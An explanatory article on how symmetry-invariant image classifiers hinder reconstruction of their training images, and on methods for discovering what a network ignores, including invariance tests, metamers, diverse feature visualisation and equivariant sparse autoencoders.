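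Minimising ½(x₁ − x₂)² shows how a search can approach symmetry without reaching it. The limit L is 2 for this function, so the theorem applies to step sizes below ½. With a step size of 0.25, a search from (3, 1) goes to (2.5, 1.5) and then (2.25, 1.75). Each step halves the difference between x₁ and x₂, so the difference never becomes zero. With a step size of exactly 0.5, the search reaches (2, 2) in one step, and with 0.6 it overshoots to (1.8, 2.2).

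Such exact landings should be rare even with large steps. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (2024) reports that the gradient step remains invertible almost everywhere when the limit on step size is removed. These theorems may not cover the kinks in ReLU networks, but between the kinks the input gradient of the network's output is constant. A step of activation maximisation therefore moves all nearby candidates by the same amount, so a random candidate has practically no chance of landing exactly on a symmetric image.

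In the example, the candidates approach the diagonal because the objective is lower there, not because the stabilisers are nested. The 2016 theorem also implies that short gradient steps from a random start practically never converge to a saddle point, where the objective is flat but would fall in some direction. So if a search on a smooth objective converges to a symmetric image, usually no small asymmetric change would have improved the objective. A search that stops after a fixed number of steps is less informative, because it may stop near a saddle point, where progress can be very slow.

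### Does the average score better?

Whether an objective favours the orbit average depends partly on its curvature. A function is concave if its value at an average of several points is at least the average of its values at those points. An invariant function has the same value f(x) at every member of an orbit, so if it is also concave, then

f(x̄) ≥ f(x),

where x̄ is the orbit average. For a convex function the inequality is reversed. The table compares one function of each kind in the unit disc.

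| Function to maximise | Curvature | Value at (1, 0) | Value at the orbit average (0.5, 0.5) | Best inputs in the disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x₁, x₂) | concave | 0 | 0.5 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| max(x₁, x₂) | convex | 1 | 0.5 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

*Global optimality under amenable symmetry constraints* (2024) states the general fact for minimising a convex function, which is equivalent to maximising a concave one. If the group is finite, averaging the orbit of any solution gives another solution. *Symmetry groups, semidefinite programs, and sums of squares* points out that without convexity, symmetry guarantees only that the solutions come in whole orbits, and none of them has to be symmetric.

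Trained networks are generally neither convex nor concave. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, a neuron with a positive output weight adds a convex term, and one with a negative output weight adds a concave term. For example, the neuron max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), averaged over both orders of its inputs, gives 2.5 at the image (3, 1). It gives 2 at (2, 2), the average of that image and its swapped copy (1, 3). With an output weight of 1, the averaged image scores lower than the original. With an output weight of −1, the scores are −2.5 for the original and −2 for the averaged image, so the averaged image scores higher.

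Curvature alone does not explain activation maximisation well. A two-class network has one output, which the search maximises for one class and minimises for the other. If the output were concave everywhere, the search would tend towards averages for the first class and away from them for the second. A real network could be concave near its maxima and convex near its minima, but invariance does not require this.

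### Neurons that respond only to the average

Group averaging provides a more specific explanation. Take a hidden neuron max(0, θ·x + b) in an averaged network with one hidden layer, and suppose it is active for every member of the orbit of x. The max then has no effect, and the neuron's averaged output is

(1/|G|) Σ (θ·gx + b) = θ·x̄ + b.

This depends only on the orbit average, and so does the parameter gradient, which is x̄ for the weights and 1 for the bias (before multiplying by the output weight). If every neuron is active either for the whole orbit or for none of it, neither method can distinguish a training image from its orbit average. The same holds for deeper averaged networks as long as all the transformed copies activate the same neurons, because the original network is then linear across the orbit.

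When the input is small, a neuron's bias can determine whether the neuron is active, and the bias is the same for every transformed copy. Activation maximisation may start from such an input. Elbaz and colleagues drew starting images with a norm of about 1, whereas a digit with 81 fully bright pixels has a norm of 9.

For example, suppose the neuron is max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1), averaged over the swap, and the search starts at (0.3, 0.1). The neuron is active for both orders of the pixels, so the input gradient is the average of (2, −1) and (−1, 2), which is (0.5, 0.5). Each step brightens both pixels equally, and after ten steps of size 1 the image is (5.3, 5.1). The pixels still differ by 0.2, as they did in the starting noise, because the gradient has no asymmetric part. The image looks almost symmetric only because its symmetric part has grown so much.

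How often this happened in the experiments depends on the sizes of the trained biases. Neurons that are active for only part of an orbit do provide information about asymmetry, but this information becomes weaker in larger groups. Such a neuron's parameter gradient is proportional to the sum of the copies for which it is active. Write the image as x = x̄ + u, where u is the asymmetric part, and suppose the neuron is active for a randomly chosen half of the n copies. Compared with its size in the original image, the asymmetric part then shrinks relative to the symmetric part by a typical factor of

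1/√(n − 1).

The factor is 1 for a group of two, 0.58 for a group of four and 0.38 for a group of eight. This fits the finding that larger groups gave worse results. The true loss may be smaller, because real neurons respond to the copies that match their weights rather than to a random half.

This also suggests why the KKT method did better than activation maximisation. When a neuron is active on only half of a two-member orbit, that half is a single image, so the trained weights can contain whole training images. The KKT method compares its candidates with all of those weights, so an orbit average would fit the equation worse than the real image. In the two-pixel network with weights (2, −1) and no bias, the gradient with respect to the weights is (1.5, 0.5) at the image (3, 1) but (2, 2) at its orbit average, (2, 2).

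If the real images do fit better, the search is at fault, not the objective. One could test this by starting the search from training images with a little noise added. If the candidates returned to the training images, the objective would be adequate and the difficulty would be reaching those images from random noise. If they moved to the orbit averages, the objective itself would favour symmetry. Elbaz and colleagues do not report such a test.

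### Restoring asymmetry during the search

The first modification that Elbaz and colleagues propose is called SAME-GD, for Symmetry-Aware Memory-Enhanced Gradient Descent. It saves an earlier point p from the search, initially the starting noise. At regular intervals, it replaces the current candidate x with

αx + (1 − α)(p − p̄),

where p̄ is the orbit average of p and α is a number between 0 and 1. Subtracting p̄ leaves only the asymmetric part of the saved point. From time to time, the program also replaces p with a mixture of the current candidate and the squared entries of its gradient.

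Suppose the candidate has drifted to (2.1, 1.9), the saved point is (3, 1), and α is 0.8. The asymmetric part of (3, 1) is (1, −1), so the new candidate is

0.8 × (2.1, 1.9) + 0.2 × (1, −1) = (1.88, 1.32).

The difference between the pixels grows from 0.2 to 0.56. Even a perfectly symmetric candidate would become asymmetric again, which can never happen with plain gradient descent.

The added asymmetry comes from noise or from earlier steps, so it provides no new information about the training images. It helps only if the objective can then turn it into the right asymmetry. The mixed results are consistent with this. SAME-GD improved the score from 0.464 to 0.429 for 50 digits and a group of two, but only from 0.471 to 0.465 for a group of eight. On 50 CIFAR-10 photographs it made the score worse, and on 100 it made no real difference.

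The small gains suggest that the gradient provides little information about the asymmetric part, especially in larger groups. If perfect symmetry were the main obstacle, a method that removes it should have helped more.

### An untrained network as a prior

The other modification worked much better. It uses an idea from *Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017). The search no longer adjusts the pixels of a candidate directly. A second, convolutional network h turns a fixed block of random noise z into the candidate,

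x = h(z; w),

and the search adjusts the weights w of this second network. The weights start at random values, and no one trains the network on any images beforehand.

Ulyanov and colleagues explained why a network of this kind works as a prior even though it can produce almost any image, including static. They measured how quickly the network could reproduce four targets: a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. It fitted the two recognisable pictures much faster than the other two, so a search with a limited number of steps tends to produce natural-looking images. Ulyanov and colleagues attribute part of this to the convolutional filters, which apply the same weights across the whole image and so favour patterns that resemble one another.

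With this prior, the KKT method's score for 50 digits improved from 0.464 to 0.285 with a group of two, and from 0.471 to 0.314 with a group of eight. Elbaz and colleagues describe the results as asymmetric and piecewise smooth, and the examples they show look like particular training digits.

The prior adds a preference for smooth shapes with little noise, and it adds asymmetry, since a network with random filters almost never produces a perfectly symmetric image. The invariant network provides neither. The prior does not supply the correct orientation, because flipping all the random filters and the input noise from left to right gives an equally likely starting point that leads to the mirrored result. It also contains no information about digits, so a recognisable 3 is better evidence about the classifier than one found using a generator trained on digits.

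It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from recovering asymmetry. Smoother images have cleaner backgrounds, which alone could lower the DSSIM of a digit considerably. The prior can also add details that the objective does not determine. When Ulyanov and colleagues used it to fill in missing regions of photographs, the objective did not depend on the missing pixels, so the content of those regions came from the surrounding picture and the structure of the network. If the KKT objective only weakly constrains a digit's asymmetric part, the prior might fill that in as well.

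Two comparisons would help to separate these effects. One is to apply the same prior to activation maximisation, for which the table has no results. The other is to match the reconstructions against digits outside the training set, because with 1,000 candidates, 50 training images and eight versions of each, some close matches could arise by chance. If the reconstructions were much closer to the training digits than to an equal number of new ones, the details must have come from the trained network.

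### Larger groups and other architectures

Elbaz and colleagues presented the work as a poster at a 2024 NeurIPS workshop, and they call the results of their two modifications preliminary. No one appears to have repeated the experiments since, or extended them to groups with more than eight members. More recent research on the KKT method has focused on ordinary networks, and Shen and colleagues describe the theory as incomplete even for those.

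Graphs and point clouds would be a much harder test. In a network averaged over all 3,628,800 orderings of ten items, a neuron active for a random half of the orderings would retain the asymmetric part at about 0.05% of its original relative strength. Networks for such data usually avoid this averaging, so the figure may have little relevance to them. The orbit average is also useless in this case, because averaging a list over all its orderings replaces every item with the mean item. A reconstruction method that ended up at this average would lose the object's shape entirely, not just its left-right differences.

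Elbaz and colleagues also suggest testing networks that become invariant by sharing parameters between transformed filters. The calculation about neurons active for the whole orbit still applies to these networks if they have one hidden layer. Deeper networks of this kind, which do not keep the transformed copies separate, might preserve more information about asymmetry.

Two changes that help with ordinary networks would also be worth trying on invariant ones. The first is to make the network wider. Tansley and colleagues found that reconstructions from 100 training examples improved with width, and all the invariant networks had layers of 1,000 neurons. The second is to use the weights from before training as well as the final ones. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* reports that such a method, applied to ordinary networks whose training stayed close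 to a simplified regime, recovered at most 23% of the training set from a network of width 1,024 but about 95% from one of width 4,096. Either change might recover a training image in some orientation instead of a blend of all orientations.

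## How can one find out what a network ignores?

Elbaz and colleagues knew which transformations their networks ignored because they had built the symmetry in. For most networks, nobody has a list of these transformations. A classifier may have learned to ignore lighting, texture or something that no one has thought to check. An optimised image doesn't reveal this, since it shows one input that excites a unit but not how that input could change and still excite the unit. Other methods search for those changes.

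### Testing a transformation

The most direct test is to pick a transformation g, run the network on x and gx for many inputs, and compare the outputs. The differences need a scale. The two-weight network with θ = (1, 0.98) gives 3.98 for (3, 1) and 3.94 for (1, 3). A gap of 0.04 is negligible if the outputs for ordinary images range from 0 to 10, but not if they all lie between 3.9 and 4. One measure that allows for this is

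R² = 1 − (mean of [f(gx) − f(x)]²) / (variance of f(gx)).

It equals 1 for an exactly invariant function and 0 when f(x) predicts f(gx) no better than the average output does. Without the division, a unit that gives nearly the same output for every image would seem invariant to every transformation.

*Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (2009) proposed tests of invariance to known transformations. Networks made of stacked autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their own input, became only modestly more invariant with each layer. Convolutional deep belief networks, another early design that learned without labels, gained substantially more per layer. The paper concludes that adding layers may not be enough to produce invariance.

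A direct test shows clearly whether a network ignores a particular transformation on the data tested, but averaging the results can hide exceptions. A classifier might ignore mirror flips in almost all photographs and still respond to them in photographs of text, so the largest differences are worth checking as well as the mean. The test's main weakness is that someone has to think of the transformation first.

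### Why almost every change seems to be ignored

Looking instead for all changes to an input that leave the response the same would turn up too many. For example, adding any multiple of (1, 2) to the input of a linear neuron with weights (2, −1) leaves its activation the same. A neuron with 784 input pixels produces only one number, so at almost any input there are 783 independent directions in which a tiny step has no effect on that number.

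In *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, Berkes and Wiskott (2006) point out that a function that ignores rotation at an ordinary input also ignores a huge number of other changes there, most of which have no simple description. At a maximum, however, every small change usually lowers the response, so there is strictly no invariance. They therefore asked instead which changes to the best input lower the response least.

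### Following a path away from the maximum

Suppose the search has found the best input x* among all inputs of norm r. To keep the norm fixed, Berkes and Wiskott move along circles on the sphere of radius r:

x(α) = cos(α)·x* + r·sin(α)·w,

where w is a direction of length 1 at right angles to x*. At α = 0 the image is x*, and at 90 degrees nothing of x* is left. The second derivative of the response along the circle measures how quickly the response starts to fall. If H is the matrix of the unit's second derivatives at x*, the slowest fall is in the direction w that makes wᵀHw largest, which a standard eigenvector calculation finds. The same calculation gives further directions in order of increasing sensitivity. The program follows each one until the response drops below 80% of the maximum or α reaches 90 degrees, and shows the images along the way as a short film.

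Suppose a unit has activation s₁² + s₂², where s₁ and s₂ measure how strongly the image contains each of two striped patterns that are identical except that one is shifted by a quarter of a cycle. On the path from the first pattern to the second, s₁ = cos α and s₂ = sin α, so the stripes slide sideways while the activation stays at cos²α + sin²α = 1. This is called phase invariance. Neuroscientists use the formula to model complex cells, which respond to stripes of one orientation wherever the light and dark bands fall.

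Berkes and Wiskott tried the method on 50 units that had learned from moving patches of natural images. For one unit, 99.6% of the response remained at 90 degrees along the path that slid the stripes, while the response fell below 80% at 55 degrees along the path that changed their orientation. Other paths changed the position, size, frequency or curvature of the pattern. Since the response always falls most slowly in some direction, they compared the results with 50,000 random functions of the same kind. By this standard, 28% of the directions were significantly insensitive, and 46 of the 50 units had at least three such directions.

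The units in that study were quadratic functions, for which H is known exactly. Stanford's *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks* extends the method to any network by computing H numerically at the best input. The five directions to which one unit was least sensitive included a shift, a rotation and a change of size. Some units with random weights also had striped best inputs, so the best inputs alone would not have distinguished them from trained units. However, the directions to which these units were least sensitive were often messy. Erhan, who had helped to introduce activation maximisation, gave a talk, *Understanding Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-training*, on similar tools for the upper layers of deep networks.

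The paths start from local information, which limits what they can find. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) objects that invariances in higher layers are too complex for second derivatives at one point to describe. Mirror flips are a simple case. For the function max(x₁, x₂), the path from (1, 0) towards (0, 1) is (cos α, sin α). The response falls to 0.71 at 45 degrees and then rises back to 1. A program with the 80% rule stops at 37 degrees and never reaches the swapped input. Stanford's *Algorithm details for visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* uses a threshold of 70%, which is just low enough for the path to reach it. To be found in a larger image, the mirrored version would also have to lie in one of the few directions the program follows.

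*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* collects the training patches that activate a unit most and shows which structures in each patch cause the activation. These patches can differ greatly from one another, but they only show variations that occur in the training data.

### Optimising a batch of different images

Random starts can find distant inputs when a unit is invariant to a mirror flip, because the two versions are separate peaks and the starting noise determines which one the search climbs. They are less reliable when the invariance is to sliding or turning a pattern. Those versions form a continuous ridge, and if the unit is only approximately invariant, the ridge has a highest point where many searches end up.

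Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, using a model of a complex cell whose response stayed above 80% of its maximum for every position of the stripes. Four of six searches ended at the same image, so anyone looking at the results would have thought the cell responded to stripes in only one position.

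Their solution was to optimise n images together and reward them for being different:

maximise Σ a(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The first term is the activation. In the second term, P(xᵢ) is the probability of the image under a model of natural images, and α here is a fixed weight, not an angle. The third term is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch.

Using the smallest distance between images is important because a high average distance does not mean that the images cover the whole range. Suppose a unit responds equally to a bar at any position from 0 to 1, and the search produces four images. If two images have the bar at 0 and two have it at 1, the average distance is 0.67. If the four positions are evenly spaced, the average is only 0.56, although these images show the invariance much better. The smallest distance is 0 for the first set and 0.33 for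 the second, so maximising it favours the evenly spaced set.

The number λ controls how much activation the search gives up for variety. Cadena and colleagues tried a range of values and, for each unit, kept the largest one at which the average activation stayed above 90% of the maximum. In one layer of VGG-19, an older image classifier, the smallest distance at least doubled for all 256 units and increased 100-fold for some. Units in a copy of the network with random weights showed much less invariance, so training must have produced most of it.

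The images suggested two kinds of unit. Texture detectors respond to a pattern wherever it falls within their part of the image. One such detector responded to a dark grid on a brighter background, regardless of where the lines were or which way they ran. Shape detectors respond only when the pattern is in a particular place, but its details can vary, such as the colour and size of a circle.

To check the texture detectors, Cadena and colleagues optimised a larger picture so that every crop of it would activate the unit. This worked for texture detectors but failed for shape detectors. They also averaged pairs of equally good images from a batch. The averages still activated shape detectors strongly, but averaging blurred the patterns that texture detectors respond to, which could ruin their response.

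ResNet-50 was trained on the same task with the same photographs, but it had almost no phase-invariant units in the early layers examined. Two networks can therefore reach similar accuracy while ignoring different things.

The distance d affects what the batch reveals. Cadena and colleagues measured it by the activations in the layer just before the unit. If that layer has already discarded colour, the unit must ignore colour too, but varying colour does not increase d, so the search does not favour it. A known symmetry causes the opposite problem, because the batch can fill up with mirrored copies of one pattern. A possible remedy is the distance that Elbaz and colleagues use to score reconstructions. It treats an image and its mirror image as identical, so the batch would have to vary in some other way.

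### Inputs that a network treats alike and people do not

A search for invariance does not have to begin with a maximum. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, took a photograph x₀ and searched for a different image with the same activations h in a chosen layer:

minimise ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ / ‖h(x₀)‖,

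starting from noise. The result is a model metamer. The name comes from research on colour vision, where metamers are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look the same. Every later layer receives the same activations for both images, so the network's answer is the same too. Earlier layers may respond to the two images quite differently.

Suppose the layer computes only x₁ + x₂ for the two-pixel image, and the target is (3, 1). A search that starts from the noise (0.3, 0.1) brightens both pixels equally until their sum is 4, and stops at (2.1, 1.9). The sum now matches the target's, but the difference between the pixels is still 0.2, as it was in the noise. A metamer can therefore look noisy in exactly the respects that the layer ignores.

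Feather and colleagues made metamers for ten image classifiers and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than the activations of random pairs of images matched each other, and if the network put the metamer and the original in the same class. People recognised fewer metamers as the matched layer got deeper. For the last layers, people were close to guessing, and many of the images looked like noise. The same happened with two networks that recognise spoken words, and with networks trained without labels. Some changes to training or architecture made the metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as natural images or sounds.

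A classifier would naturally ignore anything its task does not require. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has invariances of its own, beyond those the task requires, because metamers that people found hard to recognise also tended to be hard for other networks.

A single unrecognisable metamer proves that the network ignores differences people rely on. A recognisable one proves much less, since the same activations may also fit images that nobody could recognise. It can also be hard to tell from a metamer which kinds of change the network ignores. Coloured static shows that the network ignores a great deal, but not whether it would ignore a rotation. If the matched layer is exactly flip-invariant, a search from random noise is as likely to match the mirrored photograph as the original, and a researcher could easily overlook the flip among the other differences.

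The test also works in only one direction, since it starts from what the network ignores and then asks people. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) explored what people ignore. They changed a photograph step by step in directions taken from a network's layers, and used each viewer's answers to find when the change became visible. People were less sensitive to changes based on an early layer than on a later one. Kamao and colleagues take this as a sign that the network's early processing matches human vision less well. This interpretation is compatible with the trouble people had with late-layer metamers, because viewers in this study judged whether two images looked the same, not what they showed.

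### Stretch-and-Squeeze

Metamers have to match a whole layer, which may contain many thousands of activations. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, ask for less and go further. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, starts from a reference image x*, usually the optimised image of a unit, and has two objectives:

- **Stretch:** make ‖h(x) − h(x*)‖ as large as possible, where h is either the pixels or the activations of an earlier layer.
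- **Squeeze:** keep |a(x) − a(x*)|, the change in the unit's activation, as small as possible.

Reversing the two objectives gives adversarial examples.

The search ranks images highest if no other candidate beats them on both objectives, rather than combining the objectives into one score. Suppose three candidates have distances of 10, 8 and 6 from the reference and change the activation by 3, 1 and 2. The first two rank above the third, because the second is further from the reference than the third and also changes the activation less.

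An image generator turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture, and an evolutionary algorithm varies these numbers and keeps the more successful lists. The program needs only measured activations, not gradients. It could therefore be used on living neurons, although Tausani and colleagues have so far tested it only on artificial networks. They presented the work as a poster at the ICLR 2026 conference.

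The main test covered 77 class outputs of a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples. The stretched images lay at an average distance of 271 from the reference in pixel space, and the units kept about two thirds of their activation. Rotating, shifting and rescaling, the transformations people usually test, did not move the reference as far, yet the most extreme of them reduced the activation much more.

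Each image has 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1, so two images can be at most √150,528 ≈ 388 apart. A distance of 271 means that a typical colour value changed by about 0.7, which is possible only if large areas go from dark to bright or the reverse. This fits the finding that stretching in pixel space mainly changed brightness and contrast. Which invariance appears depends largely on the layer where distance is measured. When Tausani and colleagues used a middle layer, texture and colour changed instead, and when they used a deep layer, the viewpoint or the number of objects changed.

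"Invariant" is also a loose description of images that lose an average of 34% of the activation. Berkes and Wiskott stopped their paths at a 20% loss, and Cadena and colleagues allowed 10%.

In a test, 25 people recognised the adversarially trained network's optimised images about as well as real photographs. Its stretched images were harder to recognise when the stretching took place in a deeper layer. For an ordinary ResNet50, the stretched images were harder to recognise overall, but became easier with depth. Activation maximisation alone would have missed both trends, and would have suggested that the adversarially trained network recognises objects much as people do.

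Stretch-and-Squeeze is poorly suited to finding a mirror symmetry. Its images were much further from the reference than two ordinary photographs usually are from each other, and a mirrored copy of the reference is unlikely to be that far from it. Even if the network were exactly flip-invariant, the search would usually arrive at a drastic change of brightness instead. The search can also only find images that the generator can produce.

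### Looking before the pooling step

All these methods treat the unit as a black box or nearly so. If the invariance comes from pooling over equivariant units, it is often easier to look at those units directly, because they still contain the information that pooling discards.

In the two-pixel network, the hidden units are h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, 2x₂ − x₁):

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Mean of h₁ and h₂ |
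|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

The output is the same for both images, but the image the network received can be identified from the hidden units. These units also show how the invariance arises, since the inputs that activate them most are swapped versions of each other and the network gives the two units equal weight. A researcher can find the best input for every unit in a layer, look for sets of units whose best inputs match in this way, and then check whether the next layer treats the units in each set alike.

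Networks without built-in symmetry can also learn transformed copies of one detector. In 2020, Olah and colleagues found rotated copies in an image classifier. Finding such copies gives the researcher a transformation to test, but it does not prove that the output is invariant, because the copies may not match exactly and the next layer may weight them differently. A direct test can then determine whether the output is invariant. When the invariance is built in, none of these methods recovers the orientation of the training images.

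### Sparse autoencoders that allow for symmetry

Matching units by eye is impractical in a large network, and single units often respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders help with the second problem by rewriting a layer's activations as combinations of a few simpler features, but they handle symmetry poorly. If the layer responds differently to an object and its rotated copy, an ordinary sparse autoencoder may need a separate feature for every orientation, and nothing in the result shows that these features are related.

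Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, separate what is in the image from how it is turned. They train the autoencoder to produce the same features for every transformed copy of an input. Separately, they fit a matrix M that predicts how a transformation changes the layer's activations:

h(gx) ≈ M h(x).

For the hidden layer in the table above, M swaps the two entries, turning (5, 0) into (0, 5). After pooling, the activation is 2.5 either way, so M multiplies it by 1. The closer M is to the identity matrix, the more the layer ignores the transformation.

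Erdogan and Lucic measured how well they could predict a layer's activations after quarter-turns of the image, first by assuming that the activations stay the same and then by using the fitted matrix. The table below gives the R² scores. Its first column is a direct invariance test of the kind described earlier.

| Network | Images | Assuming no change | With fitted M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder | simple shapes | 0.18 | 0.99 |
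| Fully connected autoencoder | simple shapes | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer | simple shapes | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| ZooBot | galaxies | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| DinoBloom | blood cells | 0.78 | 0.88 |

The small convolutional network's activations change a great deal when the image is rotated, but the change is almost perfectly predictable. A direct test alone would have shown only that the network is not invariant. A single matrix does not fully capture the effect of rotation on the blood-cell network, where about 12% of the variation remains unexplained.

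To test whether the features were useful, Erdogan and Lucic trained simple classifiers on them for tasks such as naming the type of a galaxy or blood cell. Features from the equivariant autoencoders gave the most accurate classifiers on all three kinds of image, and on the galaxies they did as well as the layer's full activations. Yet for the vision transformer, the galaxies and the blood cells, the equivariant autoencoders were generally worse than ordinary ones at reconstructing the activations, which is the usual measure of quality. A test on artificial data with known features suggests why. Ordinary autoencoders reconstructed these data better, but as the number of features grew, they were worse at recovering the true ones. Erdogan and Lucic suspect that the ordinary autoencoders learned mixtures that help with reconstruction but don't correspond to real features.

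Training forces the autoencoder's features to be the same in every orientation, so their invariance comes partly from the autoencoder and does not show that the network treats the orientations alike. The fitted matrix is better evidence because it describes the network's activations without that constraint. A useful feature may also play no part in the network's decisions. The method can find unexpected features, but the researcher has to choose the group of transformations in advance, so it would not reveal that the network ignores a transformation outside that group.
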